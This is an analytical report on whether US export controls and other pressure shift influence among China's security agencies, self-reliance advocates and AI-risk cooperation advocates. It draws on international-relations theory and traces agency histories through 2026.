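# How US Hostility Shifts Power Inside China's AI Policy Bureaucracy

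## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Artificial intelligence became a central area of US-China rivalry in the 2020s. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train and run AI systems, and of the machines used to make those chips. Other hostile measures include investment bans, visa limits, and the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations to which American firms can export only with a licence that the department usually refuses. This report calls all of these measures "US pressure". Washington has tightened them in some years and loosened them in others.

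One criticism of US pressure on China is that it strengthens the officials in Beijing who put security and self-reliance first, and weakens the scientists and policy experts who want to cooperate with foreigners on the severe risks of AI. If that is true, a US policy meant to guard against a hostile China helps to make China hostile. It also makes an agreement on AI risk, which Washington may later need, harder to reach, because such an agreement requires people in Beijing who want one and whom the leadership listens to.

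The claim concerns three groups. The security agencies are the Ministry of State Security (intelligence and counter-espionage), the Ministry of Public Security (the police) and the Communist Party's Central National Security Commission. Self-reliance advocates are the officials, planners and firms that want Chinese chips and software to replace foreign ones. Advocates of risk cooperation are scientists, scholars and former diplomats who want to work with foreigners on severe AI risks. Either of the first two groups can gain without the other, though commentators often call both "hard-liners". For example, a chip factory can win a subsidy without counter-espionage officers gaining a say over AI.

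The chip controls could be justified even if the claim is true. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, notes that a competitive policy can still be right when its military benefits exceed the political benefits of cooperation. A US official who accepted the claim would still have to weigh slower Chinese AI development against a more hardline Chinese government.

### From the outside in

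The general form of the argument is much older than the dispute over chips. In 1959 the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz sorted explanations of war into three "images". The first image looks for causes in human nature and individual leaders, the second in how a state is organised at home, and the third in the international system, which has no authority above the states. A second-image explanation therefore treats a country's regime or ruling coalition as the cause of its behaviour abroad.

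Peter Gourevitch (1978), in *The second image reversed*, asked how far events outside a country shape its domestic politics, rather than the reverse. His two main channels are the world economy and military competition between states. He also names ideas, invasion, and "meddling", such as spying and foreign subsidies to newspapers, but sets them aside. Within the affected country, he distinguishes regime type, the institutions through which the country makes decisions, from coalition pattern, the mix of groups that dominate it. The claim about Beijing concerns the coalition pattern, since hardly anyone thinks that chip controls will change the one-party regime.

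Prussia is Gourevitch's classic case of the military channel. It lay on an open plain among strong neighbours, so military matters were always important, and this gave the army and the Crown far more influence than they would have had somewhere safer. The English Channel protected England, which needed a navy more than a standing army and could safely have a parliament. Part of the reason is that defence calls for speed, secrecy and a single authority, which representative assemblies cannot supply. As more of a country's business comes to count as defence, more of it goes to those who can meet those needs.

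Trade affects domestic politics through profit and loss. When world prices fell after 1873, landowners and industrialists in Germany and France won high tariffs, which prolonged their political position. In Britain, cheap grain weakened the landed aristocracy. Gourevitch also takes up the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron's argument that late industrialisers face higher entry costs and so need more central coordination than early ones did. Both points are relevant to self-reliance advocates in China. An export control resembles a tariff imposed by a foreign government, because it keeps the best foreign chips out of the Chinese market and gives domestic chipmakers customers they could not have won on quality.

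People can also use foreign rivalry against one another at home. Gourevitch gives the example of the United States in the late 1940s and early 1950s, when rivalry with the Soviet Union served to justify purges of leftists in unions, universities, business and government.

Gourevitch thinks outside pressure can explain only so much. Prussia and Poland faced similar dangers and similar markets, yet Prussia built a powerful military state while Poland was partitioned by its neighbours. Short of occupation, outside pressure leaves a country some leeway, and how the country uses it depends on its own politics. Gourevitch also proposes a test for scholars who explain policy by the structure of the state, and it applies well to China. If a country's policy is what one would expect from its position in the world, no more elaborate explanation is needed. For example, a country that loses access to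 foreign chips will try to make its own, whichever faction is stronger.

### How threats enter a domestic debate

Gourevitch explains why outside pressure might move power around, but says less about what happens when one government threatens another. The usual starting point for that question is the work of the political scientist Robert Jervis. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis starts from the premise that the lack of an international sovereign makes it hard even for states content with the status quo to reach their common goals. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer leave others less safe. This is the security dilemma, which *The Security Dilemma Revisited* treats as the rational foundation of what Jervis called the spiral model.

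MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout for a course on American foreign policy, describes two ways a conflict can escalate. In the spiral model, one state punishes another to improve its behaviour, but the other becomes angry or frightened and acts more belligerently. The first state concludes that the punishment was too mild and increases it. In the deterrence model, the mistake is making concessions, because the other state believes its threats produced them and demands more. Which model fits depends on the opponent, including whether it has large undeclared aims and whether it sees itself as an aggressor. Glaser adds a type that both models overlook, a state that is both greedy and insecure. Pressure on such a state may restrain its greed but also increase its fear.

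The simplest version of the spiral model treats a state as if it were one frightened person. Glaser adds domestic politics, arguing that a government's view of its opponent can change either because its leaders learn something or because people who already held a different view gain power over those who did not. The difference matters a great deal for China, where outsiders could mistake one leader's change of mind for the victory of a faction. Glaser also says that moderates can survive a rival's hostility by arguing that the rival is only reacting to their own country's earlier conduct. He thinks this argument will probably not hold for long unless the rival soon answers restraint with restraint.

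Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's *Conflict among nations* (1977), a study of bargaining in international crises, describes how offers and threats can change the coalition behind an opponent's policy, in a passage quoted in Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). If the opponent's hard-line majority includes a few waverers, a compromise offer that suits them may bring them over and produce a new majority. If the opponent's conciliatory policy rests on a thin soft-line coalition, coercion needs care because it may drive waverers to the hard-line side. The effect of a threat thus depends on how close the balance was before it arrived, and pressure could change little where hard-liners already held every important post.

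Putnam's own contribution is the two-level game, in which a leader negotiates at once with foreign governments and with the groups at home whose consent the deal requires. The deals those groups would accept form the leader's "win-set". Foreign pressure can "reverberate" at home and change what they will accept. Putnam's main case, the Bonn summit of 1978, runs against the claim about Beijing. There, West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of national output, Japan pledged new efforts towards 7% growth, and President Carter promised to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. In each government, a minority already wanted the policy but could get it through only with the help of foreign pressure. American negotiators sometimes invited their foreign counterparts to press harder.

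Foreign pressure can therefore help the people in a country who want what the foreign government wants. Putnam expects this to happen more often between countries with close relations and over economic rather than military issues. He thinks backlash is more likely when the domestic audience sees the source of the pressure as an adversary. By these criteria, US pressure on China over AI chips seems unlikely to work as it did at Bonn. Putnam adds that backlash is probably the rarer outcome, since governments avoid public pressure that they know to be counterproductive. But this assumes they can tell when pressure will backfire, and Snyder and Diesing found that governments in crises seldom tried to assess each other's internal politics and did it badly when they tried.

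Bonn also involved elected governments. China's leaders do not really need a legislature's consent, and Putnam observes that envoys of an entrenched dictatorship cannot credibly claim that domestic opinion constrains them. The model is still somewhat useful for China, because ministries and firms must carry out the leadership's decisions and can argue beforehand about what those decisions should be. Even for democracies, it is open to dispute how far leaders consider domestic politics when they negotiate abroad. *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (2010) challenges Putnam's account with archival research on the Vietnam talks.

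### Four routes to power in Beijing

Applied to China, this body of theory suggests four ways US pressure could strengthen one group and weaken another. They can operate together, but they leave different evidence.

The most general route is a change in how officials classify AI questions. A question about chips or research exchanges can belong to economic policy, science policy, diplomacy or security, and the label helps to decide who attends the meeting. China's leader, Xi Jinping, had already broadened the definition of security in April 2014, when he announced the overall national security concept. Under this doctrine, security covers politics, the economy, technology and much else, with the Party's rule first. A hostile act from Washington makes it easier to argue that a given AI question is a security matter, which favours the security agencies above all.

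A second way US hostility can shift power is through money and responsibilities, and self-reliance advocates stand to gain the most this way. If foreign chips could stop arriving at any moment, a planner who has spent years asking for a domestic substitute has a better case for funding, and a ministry has a better case for a new office to spend it. Once the office and funding exist, some people will have a stake in keeping them.

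The third route is reputational. If a scientist told officials that Americans would respond to Chinese restraint, new sanctions make that prediction look naive. The scientist may keep the post and title but no longer be asked for memos, a loss of influence that is hard to observe from abroad. Soft-liners in Snyder and Diesing's thin coalition can lose credibility in the same way.

Contact itself can also become harder. Each country's AI experts learn much of what they know about their counterparts in Track II meetings, unofficial talks whose participants often report back to their governments. If US pressure raises suspicion in China, a Chinese researcher may need more approvals to travel, or may decide that an invitation is not worth the questions afterwards. But Washington can also restrict contact without any change in Beijing. If an American consulate refuses a Chinese scientist a visa,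 the scientist loses influence over the talks, but Chinese security officials need not have gained any, so a drop in contact does not by itself show that power has shifted inside China.

### What to look for

People outside the leadership cannot observe an agency's influence directly, so they have to infer it from indicators. One is the order of names on a joint regulation, since the agency that signs first usually led the drafting. Others are who heads a delegation, which body receives new duties or money, and whose wording appears in the leadership's speeches and documents. Each can mislead. An agency may lead a delegation because the foreign side sent an official of matching rank, and leaders may borrow the language of AI risk from scientists but give the work to the police. An inference is safer when several indicators change together, in the months after a US measure, and in a field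 the measure affected.

Testimony deserves more suspicion than documents. Snyder and Diesing describe negotiators who exploit divisions in their own government by warning the other side that their rivals would be worse to deal with. A Chinese diplomat who tells an American visitor that sanctions strengthen the hard-liners may be right, but would have a reason to say so even if it were false.

Three other explanations compete with the claim. Some people expect pressure to strengthen those in Beijing who favour concessions, because it makes defiance more harmful to China. The Bonn summit shows that this mechanism exists, and a Chinese firm that loses its best supplier has good reason to lobby for a settlement. Evidence on coercion in general gives this explanation less support. *Flexibility and Firmness in Crisis Bargaining* reports that firmness alone, through threats and coercion, gives no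 substantial advantage in crises. George's *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* uses as one example the US demands in Bosnia in 1993, which came with allusions to air strikes and calls for tougher sanctions. In such cases the target at least knows what it could do to end the threat. But if a control is meant to deny China a capability whatever China does, those who favour concessions cannot argue that conceding would get it lifted.

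A second rival explanation is that US pressure changed little because China had already set its course. The 2014 doctrine came eight years before the October 2022 controls. On this view, American measures gave Chinese officials a new justification for what they were going to do anyway.

The remaining alternative is that Xi alone changed policy. In this account, he saw the controls, drew his own conclusions and gave orders, and no group gained power relative to the others. This is Glaser's individual learning, and Putnam also allows that a chief negotiator may have his own idea of the national interest and can veto a deal that everyone else would accept. This is the hardest alternative to distinguish from the claim, because both predict a harder policy soon after a hostile act.

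| Explanation | What to expect when US pressure rises | What to expect when it eases |
|---|---|---|
| Power shifts towards security agencies or self-reliance advocates | They gain leads, duties or money soon afterwards; advocates of risk cooperation lose access or see their wording disappear | Delegations and foreign contacts recover first; new offices and funds mostly stay |
| Pressure strengthens those who favour concessions | Officials who want a deal take the lead; Beijing offers something Washington asked for | After a bargain, the dealmakers gain standing; after unearned relief, they lose their main argument |
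| The course was already set | Trends continue at their earlier pace, on the dates of China's own planning calendar | Nothing much changes |
| Xi decides alone | Policy changes while the same bodies keep the same duties | Policy can reverse quickly, again with no reshuffle |

Periods of easing are useful tests because hostile acts and hard policies have so often occurred together. They are also where defenders of the claim could most easily explain away contrary evidence. They could count it as confirmation if hard-liners lose ground when pressure falls, but say that bureaucracies never give anything back if they don't. To prevent this, researchers need to decide beforehand which indicators should change. A ministry can replace the head of a delegation in a week, but it rarely gives up a bureau. The reason for the easing also matters. If Washington retreats after Chinese retaliation, hard-liners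 can take the credit, consistent with the deterrence model, and easing may then strengthen the same people that pressure did.

### How much an observation is worth

Some evidence fits the claim but supports it only slightly. Suppose Beijing launches a new push for home-made chips after a round of US controls. To use invented numbers, such a push is 90% likely if the claim is true and 80% likely if it is false, since a country in China's position would want its own chips anyway. Seeing the push therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 90/80, or 1.125, so a reader who began at 50% should move to about 53%. Multiplying the odds by four would take twelve independent observations of this kind, and chip subsidies in consecutive years are not independent.

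Now suppose instead that, within months of a new US measure, the leadership transfers the lead in AI talks with foreigners from the foreign ministry to a security agency, and no scandal or scheduled reorganisation explains the change. Say, again with invented numbers, that this is 40% likely if the claim is true and 10% likely if it is false. Even someone who believed the claim would be somewhat surprised. But the change is four times as likely if the claim is true, so the same reader should go from 50% to 80% confidence in the claim.

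The absence of a predicted event would also lower a reader's confidence in the claim. On the same figures, a failure to push for home-made chips would be 10% likely if the claim is true and 20% likely if it is false, so it would lower that confidence from 50% to 33%. A failure to hand the talks to a security agency would lower it only to 40%.

In these calculations, "false" covers three rival explanations, and an observation can be strong evidence against one but useless against another. If a chip subsidy appears suddenly after a US control, outside the normal planning calendar, that is evidence against the view that the course was already set, but not against the view that Xi simply ordered the subsidy himself.

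## Who decides AI policy in Beijing

In late 2026, about ten state and Communist Party bodies share the work of making AI policy in China, and several have gained or lost responsibilities in the past few years. Knowing what each one controls and how it came to control it helps in judging whether US pressure moved power between them.

Ministries and regulators write nearly all the binding rules. Party commissions rank above them, and each is a group of senior leaders who set the direction in one field. Each commission has an office for its daily work, which is often a ministry or regulator under a second name. For example, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, data and most AI services, is also the office of the Party's cyberspace commission. Xi, the Politburo and the Politburo's smaller Standing Committee are at the top.

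*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) found little sign that Xi made the key decisions behind China's first AI regulations, although many foreign observers assume he decides everything important. State media did not credit him with directing the regulations, as they often do in other fields, and many provisions came from think tanks or academics. Xi set broad goals, such as his 2018 call for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable, and officials worked out the details without contradicting him. But this evidence ends in July 2023 and concerns rules for algorithms and chatbots. Xi may be much more involved in decisions about chips or talks with Washington.

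Below Xi, several leaders each oversee part of AI policy. Cai Qi, his chief of staff, chairs the cyberspace commission and has a post on the Central National Security Commission. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, oversees economic planning and science. In July 2026 Ding told members of China's two main scientific academies to pursue greater self-reliance, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance* (2026). He Lifeng, another vice premier, leads the trade talks with the United States and used to run the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency. Asia Society's June 2026 briefing *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* describes the system as "fragmented by design", because Xi has balanced these portfolios and kept AI out of any one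 chain of command. Xi's intentions are hard to prove, but this division leaves nobody below him able to speak for all of AI policy.

### The agencies and their interests

The middle column of the table below draws on the Asia Society briefing and Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide written after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026. Sheehan warns that parts of the guide are informed speculation. The last column, on what officials want, is more uncertain still because it is inferred from their duties and past conduct.

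| Body | What it controls in AI | What its officials tend to want |
|---|---|---|
| Central National Security Commission (Party) | Overall direction on security, including AI | Early warning of threats to Party rule |
| Central Science and Technology Commission (Party) | Major state programmes in AI, chips and data infrastructure | Chinese versions of technologies that foreigners control |
| CAC | Binding rules for AI services; registration and testing of models before release | Control of online content and, more recently, of other AI risks |
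| NDRC | Coordination between ministries; computing infrastructure; the "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy | Growth, fast adoption and a secure supply of chips |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial uses of AI; technical standards | Strong domestic industry |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research funding; long-term strategy | Original research and self-reliance |
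| Ministry of Commerce | China's own export controls; trade talks | Leverage in trade disputes |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Diplomacy on AI | Global rules made through the UN and Chinese-led bodies |
| Ministry of State Security (MSS) | Counter-espionage and intelligence; some testing for cyber vulnerabilities | Protection against foreign infiltration |
| Ministry of Public Security (the police) | Cybercrime; network security inside companies | Public order and rules it can enforce |

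The armed forces follow commercial AI through their own channel, which reports to the military leadership.

The most visible bodies are often not the strongest. Diplomats can state principles, but they lack the rank and technical staff to direct the CAC, the NDRC or the police. The commerce ministry announced in September 2026 that the first AI dialogue under the trade consultations had taken place (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). But the ministry writes few of the rules such a dialogue might cover. Sheehan finds that the people best placed to talk to Americans often have little power at home.

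The leading agency has also changed over time. After China published its national AI plan in 2017, the science ministry coordinated the work and the CAC was marginal, according to Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI policy in the DeepSeek era* (2025). The CAC took over when leaders began to worry about algorithms that choose what people read, and it wrote the first binding rules in 2021. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the leadership put the NDRC in charge of coordinating AI policy, though it never announced this. The science ministry became the office of the revived science commission in 2023 and now has little part in domestic regulation. In 2025 the industry ministry took the lead on a rule for ethics reviews that the science ministry had long promoted.

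Officials treated AI first as a field of research, then as a source of online content, and then as a resource for the whole economy. Each time, the agency that already handled that area took the lead. How officials classify AI can therefore shift power between agencies without any new hostile act from Washington.

### Bargaining between agencies

Political scientists call this kind of system "fragmented authoritarianism". The term is associated with Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg, who studied Chinese energy policy in the 1980s. In their view, authority below the top leaders is so divided that agencies make policy by bargaining with each other. A ministry cannot give binding orders to another of the same rank. It has to offer something in return for cooperation, weaken its plan, or take the dispute to a leader who outranks both. An agency whose consent the others need can delay or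 change a policy it did not propose.

China's AI rules fit this picture fairly well. According to Sheehan, the CAC drafts a rule, often with experts from think tanks under other ministries, and then brings in other agencies to sign it, which gives them a reason to help enforce it. In April 2023 the CAC published draft rules for generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The draft required developers to ensure that both training data and output were "true and accurate", which no chatbot company could guarantee. Scholars, companies and officials argued over the draft, and the final version was much less strict.

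Since mid-2023, the NDRC has signed key AI regulations directly after the CAC. Sheehan links this new role to the leadership's alarm, after ChatGPT appeared, at how far China lagged behind the United States. In this account, an American company's product prompted the change, not US government measures. The NDRC also gained influence over data policy when the National Data Administration, set up under it in 2023 to encourage the use of data, took over some of the CAC's powers. The administration's first director came from the CAC, perhaps as a compromise.

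Chinese agencies sometimes contradict each other in public. In March 2024, while Premier Li Qiang was telling foreign executives that China was open for business, the Ministry of State Security (MSS) posted a warning on social media about spying by foreign consultancies. *Counter-Espionage and State Security* (Greitens 2025), a study of the ministry by an American political scientist, suggests that either the economic and security agencies had failed to coordinate or the MSS was willing to contradict other officials openly.

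The bargaining model predates Xi's rule, and he has concentrated power far more than his recent predecessors did. When he takes a close interest in a subject, he can dictate the policy or reject any version he dislikes. So the model probably fits technical rules better than decisions about a rival power.

### How experts reach the leaders

Scientists and scholars have no vote in this bargaining, but they can supply ideas and wording. One channel is the expert committee on AI governance that the science ministry set up and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chairs. It published principles in 2019 and ethical norms in 2021, including that humans should keep control of AI. Some of its language later appeared in China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. The foreign ministry, which has few technical staff, relies heavily on a Tsinghua institute where Xue is founding dean and the former vice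 foreign minister Fu Ying is honorary dean.

A committee's influence depends partly on the ministry that hosts it. When the science ministry lost its role in regulation, its advisers may have lost access to the people writing the rules, even though no security agency had acted against them.

Experts can also shape a rule while officials are drafting it. China's 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms began as a measure to control news feeds. Journalists and academics then documented how algorithms pushed food-delivery workers into dangerous conditions, and the CAC added protections for workers. This is good evidence that outsiders can change policy, but labour conditions are a less sensitive subject than cooperation with Americans on severe AI risks, which some scholars want.

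The Politburo's study sessions give a few experts direct access to the leadership. Two have been about AI, in 2018 and April 2025. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on the 2025 session, the technology analyst Paul Triolo explains that such meetings let experts inform leaders and let Xi show officials what he wants. The speaker in 2025 was Zheng Nanning, who researches computer vision and pattern recognition. Helen Toner of Georgetown University took his selection as a sign that the Politburo was not especially interested in the newest AI systems.

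Specialists also disagreed about what Xi's remarks at the session meant. He spoke of "unprecedented" risks from AI and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought China's AI safety community was gaining influence, partly because Xi called AI a potential "global public good", a phrase from a statement that Chinese and Western scientists had issued in Venice in 2024. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou, of the consultancy Concordia AI, thought Xi had given existing policy more emphasis without changing its direction. The shared phrase is rather weak evidence for Singer's reading, since Xi had already promised in 2020 to make Chinese COVID-19 vaccines a global public good.

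Universities and think tanks also send officials internal reports, which are less visible. Lau (2025), a digest of Chinese writing on security, profiles Xiao Xi, a scholar at Jilin University who works on AI and state security. Agencies in Beijing and the provincial Party have endorsed more than 40 of her reports. An endorsement shows that someone senior approved of a report, but people outside the system can seldom tell whether the report changed a decision.

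The MSS has its own think tank, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which houses the country's main research institute on Xi's security doctrine. In 2025 its head, Fu Xiaoqiang, urged closer coordination between the Party's science and security commissions. If leaders adopted that idea, security officials would gain a regular say in research policy.

### The overall national security concept

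Xi presented this doctrine on 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission, which he chairs. Translators also call it "comprehensive" or "holistic". For its tenth anniversary, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, set out the official version in *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*. In his account, the doctrine extends to newer risks such as those from data and AI. It also treats threats at home and abroad as connected, with particular attention to the danger that foreigners will stir up unrest inside China.

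Its first priority, Party rule, is officially called political security, which Chen defines as the security of state power, the political system and its ideology. This order of priorities helps explain why China's early AI rules dealt mostly with content. A chatbot that criticised the Party was an immediate threat to political security, whereas an AI system that escaped human control was still hypothetical.

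In October 2020 the Party's Central Committee made coordinating development and security a guiding principle for the next five-year plan, and Chen compares the two to wings of one body. Almost any official can use this formula to support their own priorities. A planner can argue that China is not secure without its own chips, and a counter-espionage officer can argue that growth is worth little if foreigners can steal or sabotage its results. The formula does not specify how much growth to give up for how much security, so readers cannot tell from its appearance in a document which side won the argument.

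The Chinese word *anquan* adds to the confusion because it means both "security" and "safety". An official who calls for AI *anquan* might mean censorship, protection against spies, prevention of accidents, or all three.

The commission publicly took up AI on 30 May 2023, at its first known meeting since the Party congress of October 2022. The official account, carried in the *People's Daily* the next day, listed tasks starting with protecting political security and including better governance of the security of online data and AI. Xi also called for more public education about security, and the commission approved a document on it.

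The meeting came seven months after the chip controls, which fits the claim, but also six months after the release of ChatGPT. The commission treats nearly every field as a security matter, so it was likely to take up AI eventually. The official account mentioned no new AI role for any agency. The meeting is therefore better evidence that leaders had begun to classify AI as a security question than that a particular agency had gained power.

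In May 2025 the government published a white paper, *China's National Security in the New Era*, which stated the doctrine more fully. *New White Paper* (Erickson, 2025) provides a rough English translation. The white paper says that external security pressure is increasing and that others still control some of the core technologies China needs. It calls AI, quantum technology and biotechnology a "double-edged sword". It also objects to the "generalization of security", meaning governments' use of security to justify other policies. Xi applied this complaint to AI in July 2026, when he urged countries to oppose "overstretching" the national security concept (*Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance*, Global Times, 2026), although his own doctrine is at least as broad as those he was criticizing.

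The white paper is good evidence that Chinese officials use foreign pressure to justify their security policies. It cannot show that they would have chosen different policies without that pressure, because blaming outsiders is convenient whether or not the pressure affected their choices.

### The rise of the Ministry of State Security

The doctrine especially helped the MSS, because its job is to counter foreign infiltration. But the ministry was in a poor position when Xi came to power in late 2012. Greitens writes that Chinese authorities had reportedly just broken up a large network of American informants, some of them inside the MSS. The ministry was also rumoured to be under the influence of Zhou Yongkang, the former security chief, whom Xi distrusted and later prosecuted. It became an early target of Xi's purges.

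Xi then rebuilt the Ministry of State Security (MSS). In 2014 China passed a Counter-Espionage Law, one of the first security laws of his rule. Reforms in 2016 and 2017 moved control of local state security bureaus from local Party committees, which had influenced their staffing and budgets, to the next level up in the MSS. Edward Schwarck, an analyst whom Greitens cites, considers this the most important change in China's civilian intelligence system since the MSS was founded in 1983. In 2020 Chen Yixin, who had worked for Xi in Zhejiang province in the 2000s, began leading a further campaign to discipline the police, courts and security services. He became minister of state security in 2022.

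Under Chen the ministry became much more public. Legislators widened the definition of espionage in 2023, and Chen oversaw closer scrutiny of foreign businesses. On 31 July 2023 the MSS opened a WeChat account with a call for all of society to join in counter-espionage. It later posted a comic series for young people and stories of CIA plots that China had foiled. Some of this publicity may make the ministry look stronger than it is. Greitens treats its new visibility as an apparent sign of political influence, but notes that outsiders have few other ways to observe its work.

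### What came before the chip controls

The MSS finished its main reorganisation about five years before the October 2022 chip controls, and Xi's security doctrine is older still, so the controls cannot have caused either. This supports the view that China had already set its course, at least for the general rise of the security agencies.

Earlier foreign threats may have played a part. The exposure of the American informants gave Xi an obvious reason to want stronger counter-espionage, but it first discredited the MSS, which had failed to keep spies out of its own ranks. The ministry gained power only after Xi had purged it and put people he trusted in charge. The Zhou affair gave him a domestic reason to do the same things, and the available evidence does not show which reason mattered more. Fear of popular unrest was another motive, though Party leaders tend to suspect foreign involvement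 in unrest too.

Even if the informant network was decisive, that would support only the looser claim that American hostility in general can strengthen Chinese security agencies. It would not show that chip controls do so, because spies inside the government create work for counter-espionage officers in a way that a ban on chip sales does not.

The revised espionage law, the scrutiny of foreign firms and the WeChat account all came after October 2022, so US pressure could have contributed to them. But the MSS had also just gained a new minister, Chen, who had been urging security officials to use social media since at least 2018, and the ministry was already growing more powerful. A later gain in its power over AI would support the claim only if it were faster than this earlier trend or extended to work the ministry had previously left to others.

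### Why "hawks against doves" is too simple

These agencies don't divide neatly into hawks, who want security and self-reliance, and doves, who worry about AI risk and want to cooperate, because an official can want self-reliance and also worry about AI risk. Chen Yixin, China's counter-espionage chief, did both in his 2024 essay. In September 2026, while still minister, he called for the rapid creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

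Xi also combines these positions. At the 2025 study session, he called for China to master high-end chips and basic software and also warned of AI's unprecedented risks. An official can support any combination of China making its own chips, restraining dangerous AI and working with foreigners on those dangers. US pressure could change an official's position on one of these without changing the others.

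Agencies are mixed in the same way, and their work overlaps. The CAC, which spent years on censorship, oversaw a 2025 framework that covers loss of human control and the misuse of AI to make biological weapons. It shares responsibility for network security with the police. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Trivium China, a research firm, described the approach as speeding up development and strengthening security at once. The NDRC reportedly houses an office that coordinates the chip industry, and it is also said to oversee CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. More money or authority for the NDRC could therefore help both advocates of self-reliance and advocates of risk cooperation.

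## The 2022 chip controls and what changed in 2023

The US Commerce Department steeply increased pressure on China on 7 October 2022, when it announced chip controls that covered the whole country. Earlier controls had mostly targeted particular companies or military buyers. In 2023 Beijing reorganised its science policy, which benefited advocates of self-reliance. It then rewrote its draft rules for chatbots, on which the CAC, the main regulator of AI services, had to make concessions.

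### What Washington restricted

The rules covered chips that could both perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, explains that the rules included link speed because companies train large AI systems on many chips linked together in data centres. A powerful chip for a single machine, such as a games console, remained legal to sell. Sellers of restricted chips could apply for a licence, but officials told them to expect a refusal. At the time, the American company Nvidia had about 95% of AI chip sales in China.

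The October 2022 rules restricted production as well as sales, because a ban on sales alone would have sent Nvidia's customers to Chinese chip designers. Critics had pointed this out in September, when news broke that the department had told Nvidia and its rival AMD to stop selling their best chips to China. Under the new rules, factories anywhere that used American equipment could no longer make advanced AI chips for Chinese designers. Chinese factories could no longer buy American machines for making processors of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or better, a level that Intel had reached in 2014 and China's leading manufacturer only in 2022. Americans needed a licence to help such factories, and Chinese companies that tried to build the machines themselves lost access to American components.

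The official reason for the controls was that China used these chips and computers to develop weapons, plan military operations and commit human rights abuses, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The Commerce Department had tried narrower controls before. In 2015 it stopped Intel from selling high-end chips to a Chinese military university, but the university bought the same chips through shell companies and kept building supercomputers with them.

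Three weeks earlier, Sullivan (2022) had described a broader aim in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. He said that the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) reported that Commerce officials repeated the phrase at a public briefing on 13 October. This aim left those in Beijing who favoured concessions with little to propose, since a government can hardly promise to stay behind permanently.

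One part of the October package did reward cooperation. The department keeps an Unverified List of foreign organisations that its inspectors have been unable to check. On the same day, it added 31 names to the list and removed nine that had met its requirements. It also warned that if a government kept blocking inspections, it could move the affected companies to the much harsher Entity List within about four months.

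### How Beijing understood the controls

China's foreign ministry said the next day that the controls were meant to preserve American "technological hegemony", according to Reuters' *China says U.S. abusing trade measures with chip export controls* (2022). The commerce ministry called them "technological bullying". But it welcomed the nine removals and said that a solution good for both sides was possible, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Criticizes New US Export Controls* (2022). So the commerce ministry was conciliatory about the one measure that Chinese cooperation could affect. This is slight evidence that pressure can help those who want a deal, if a deal is available.

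The public response was otherwise mild. *China Responds to Chip Export Controls*, a survey of Chinese reactions by the newsletter ChinaTalk, found no coordinated propaganda campaign. It attributed this partly to timing, since a Party congress opened nine days after the controls and nobody wanted to draw attention to a setback. Hu Xijin, the former editor of the nationalist newspaper *Global Times*, recommended that China keep doing what it was doing and concentrate on development.

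Specialists in the chip industry were more worried. American officials described their approach as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. CSIS's *China's Semiconductor Industry Advances despite U.S. Export Controls* reports that many Chinese chip firms, trade groups and industrial planners doubted this and feared that Washington wanted to cut China out of the global industry altogether. These firms would have preferred to keep buying, selling and licensing technology internationally, so many of them were potential opponents of a costly drive for self-reliance until the controls took away that option.

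### Self-reliance before October 2022

At the congress Xi called for "a high level of self-reliance in science and technology", according to DigiChina's *How to Rebuild China’s ‘Innovation System’*. Officials spend months drafting the report to a Party congress, and the self-reliance policy was much older than that, so his call was probably not a response to the controls.

China was already planning and funding its own technology industry before the United States took any severe measure against a large Chinese technology company. In 2006 it adopted a 15-year science plan that included 16 centrally directed "megaprojects." It set up its first national chip fund in 2014, with $21 billion, and in 2015 it published Made in China 2025, a plan for advanced manufacturing. A roadmap attached to that plan called for Chinese products to largely replace imports in key industries by 2025.

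The US government took such a measure in April 2018, when it banned ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment, from buying American chips. ZTE had pleaded guilty a year earlier to selling equipment with American chips to Iran, and had then broken the terms of its settlement. The chips had no substitutes, so ZTE stopped production and was soon close to bankruptcy. President Trump rescued it at Xi's personal request.

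CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* argues that the 2018 ZTE ban, not the 2022 controls, was the turning point for China's leaders. In July 2018 the science ministry's newspaper began a series on 35 technologies that foreigners could cut off, seven of them directly related to chips. That November Tan Tieniu, a senior official at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, cited the ban in a speech to national legislators as proof that China needed its own core components. Xi used the term "self-reliance" that month, though state media removed it from their foreign editions.

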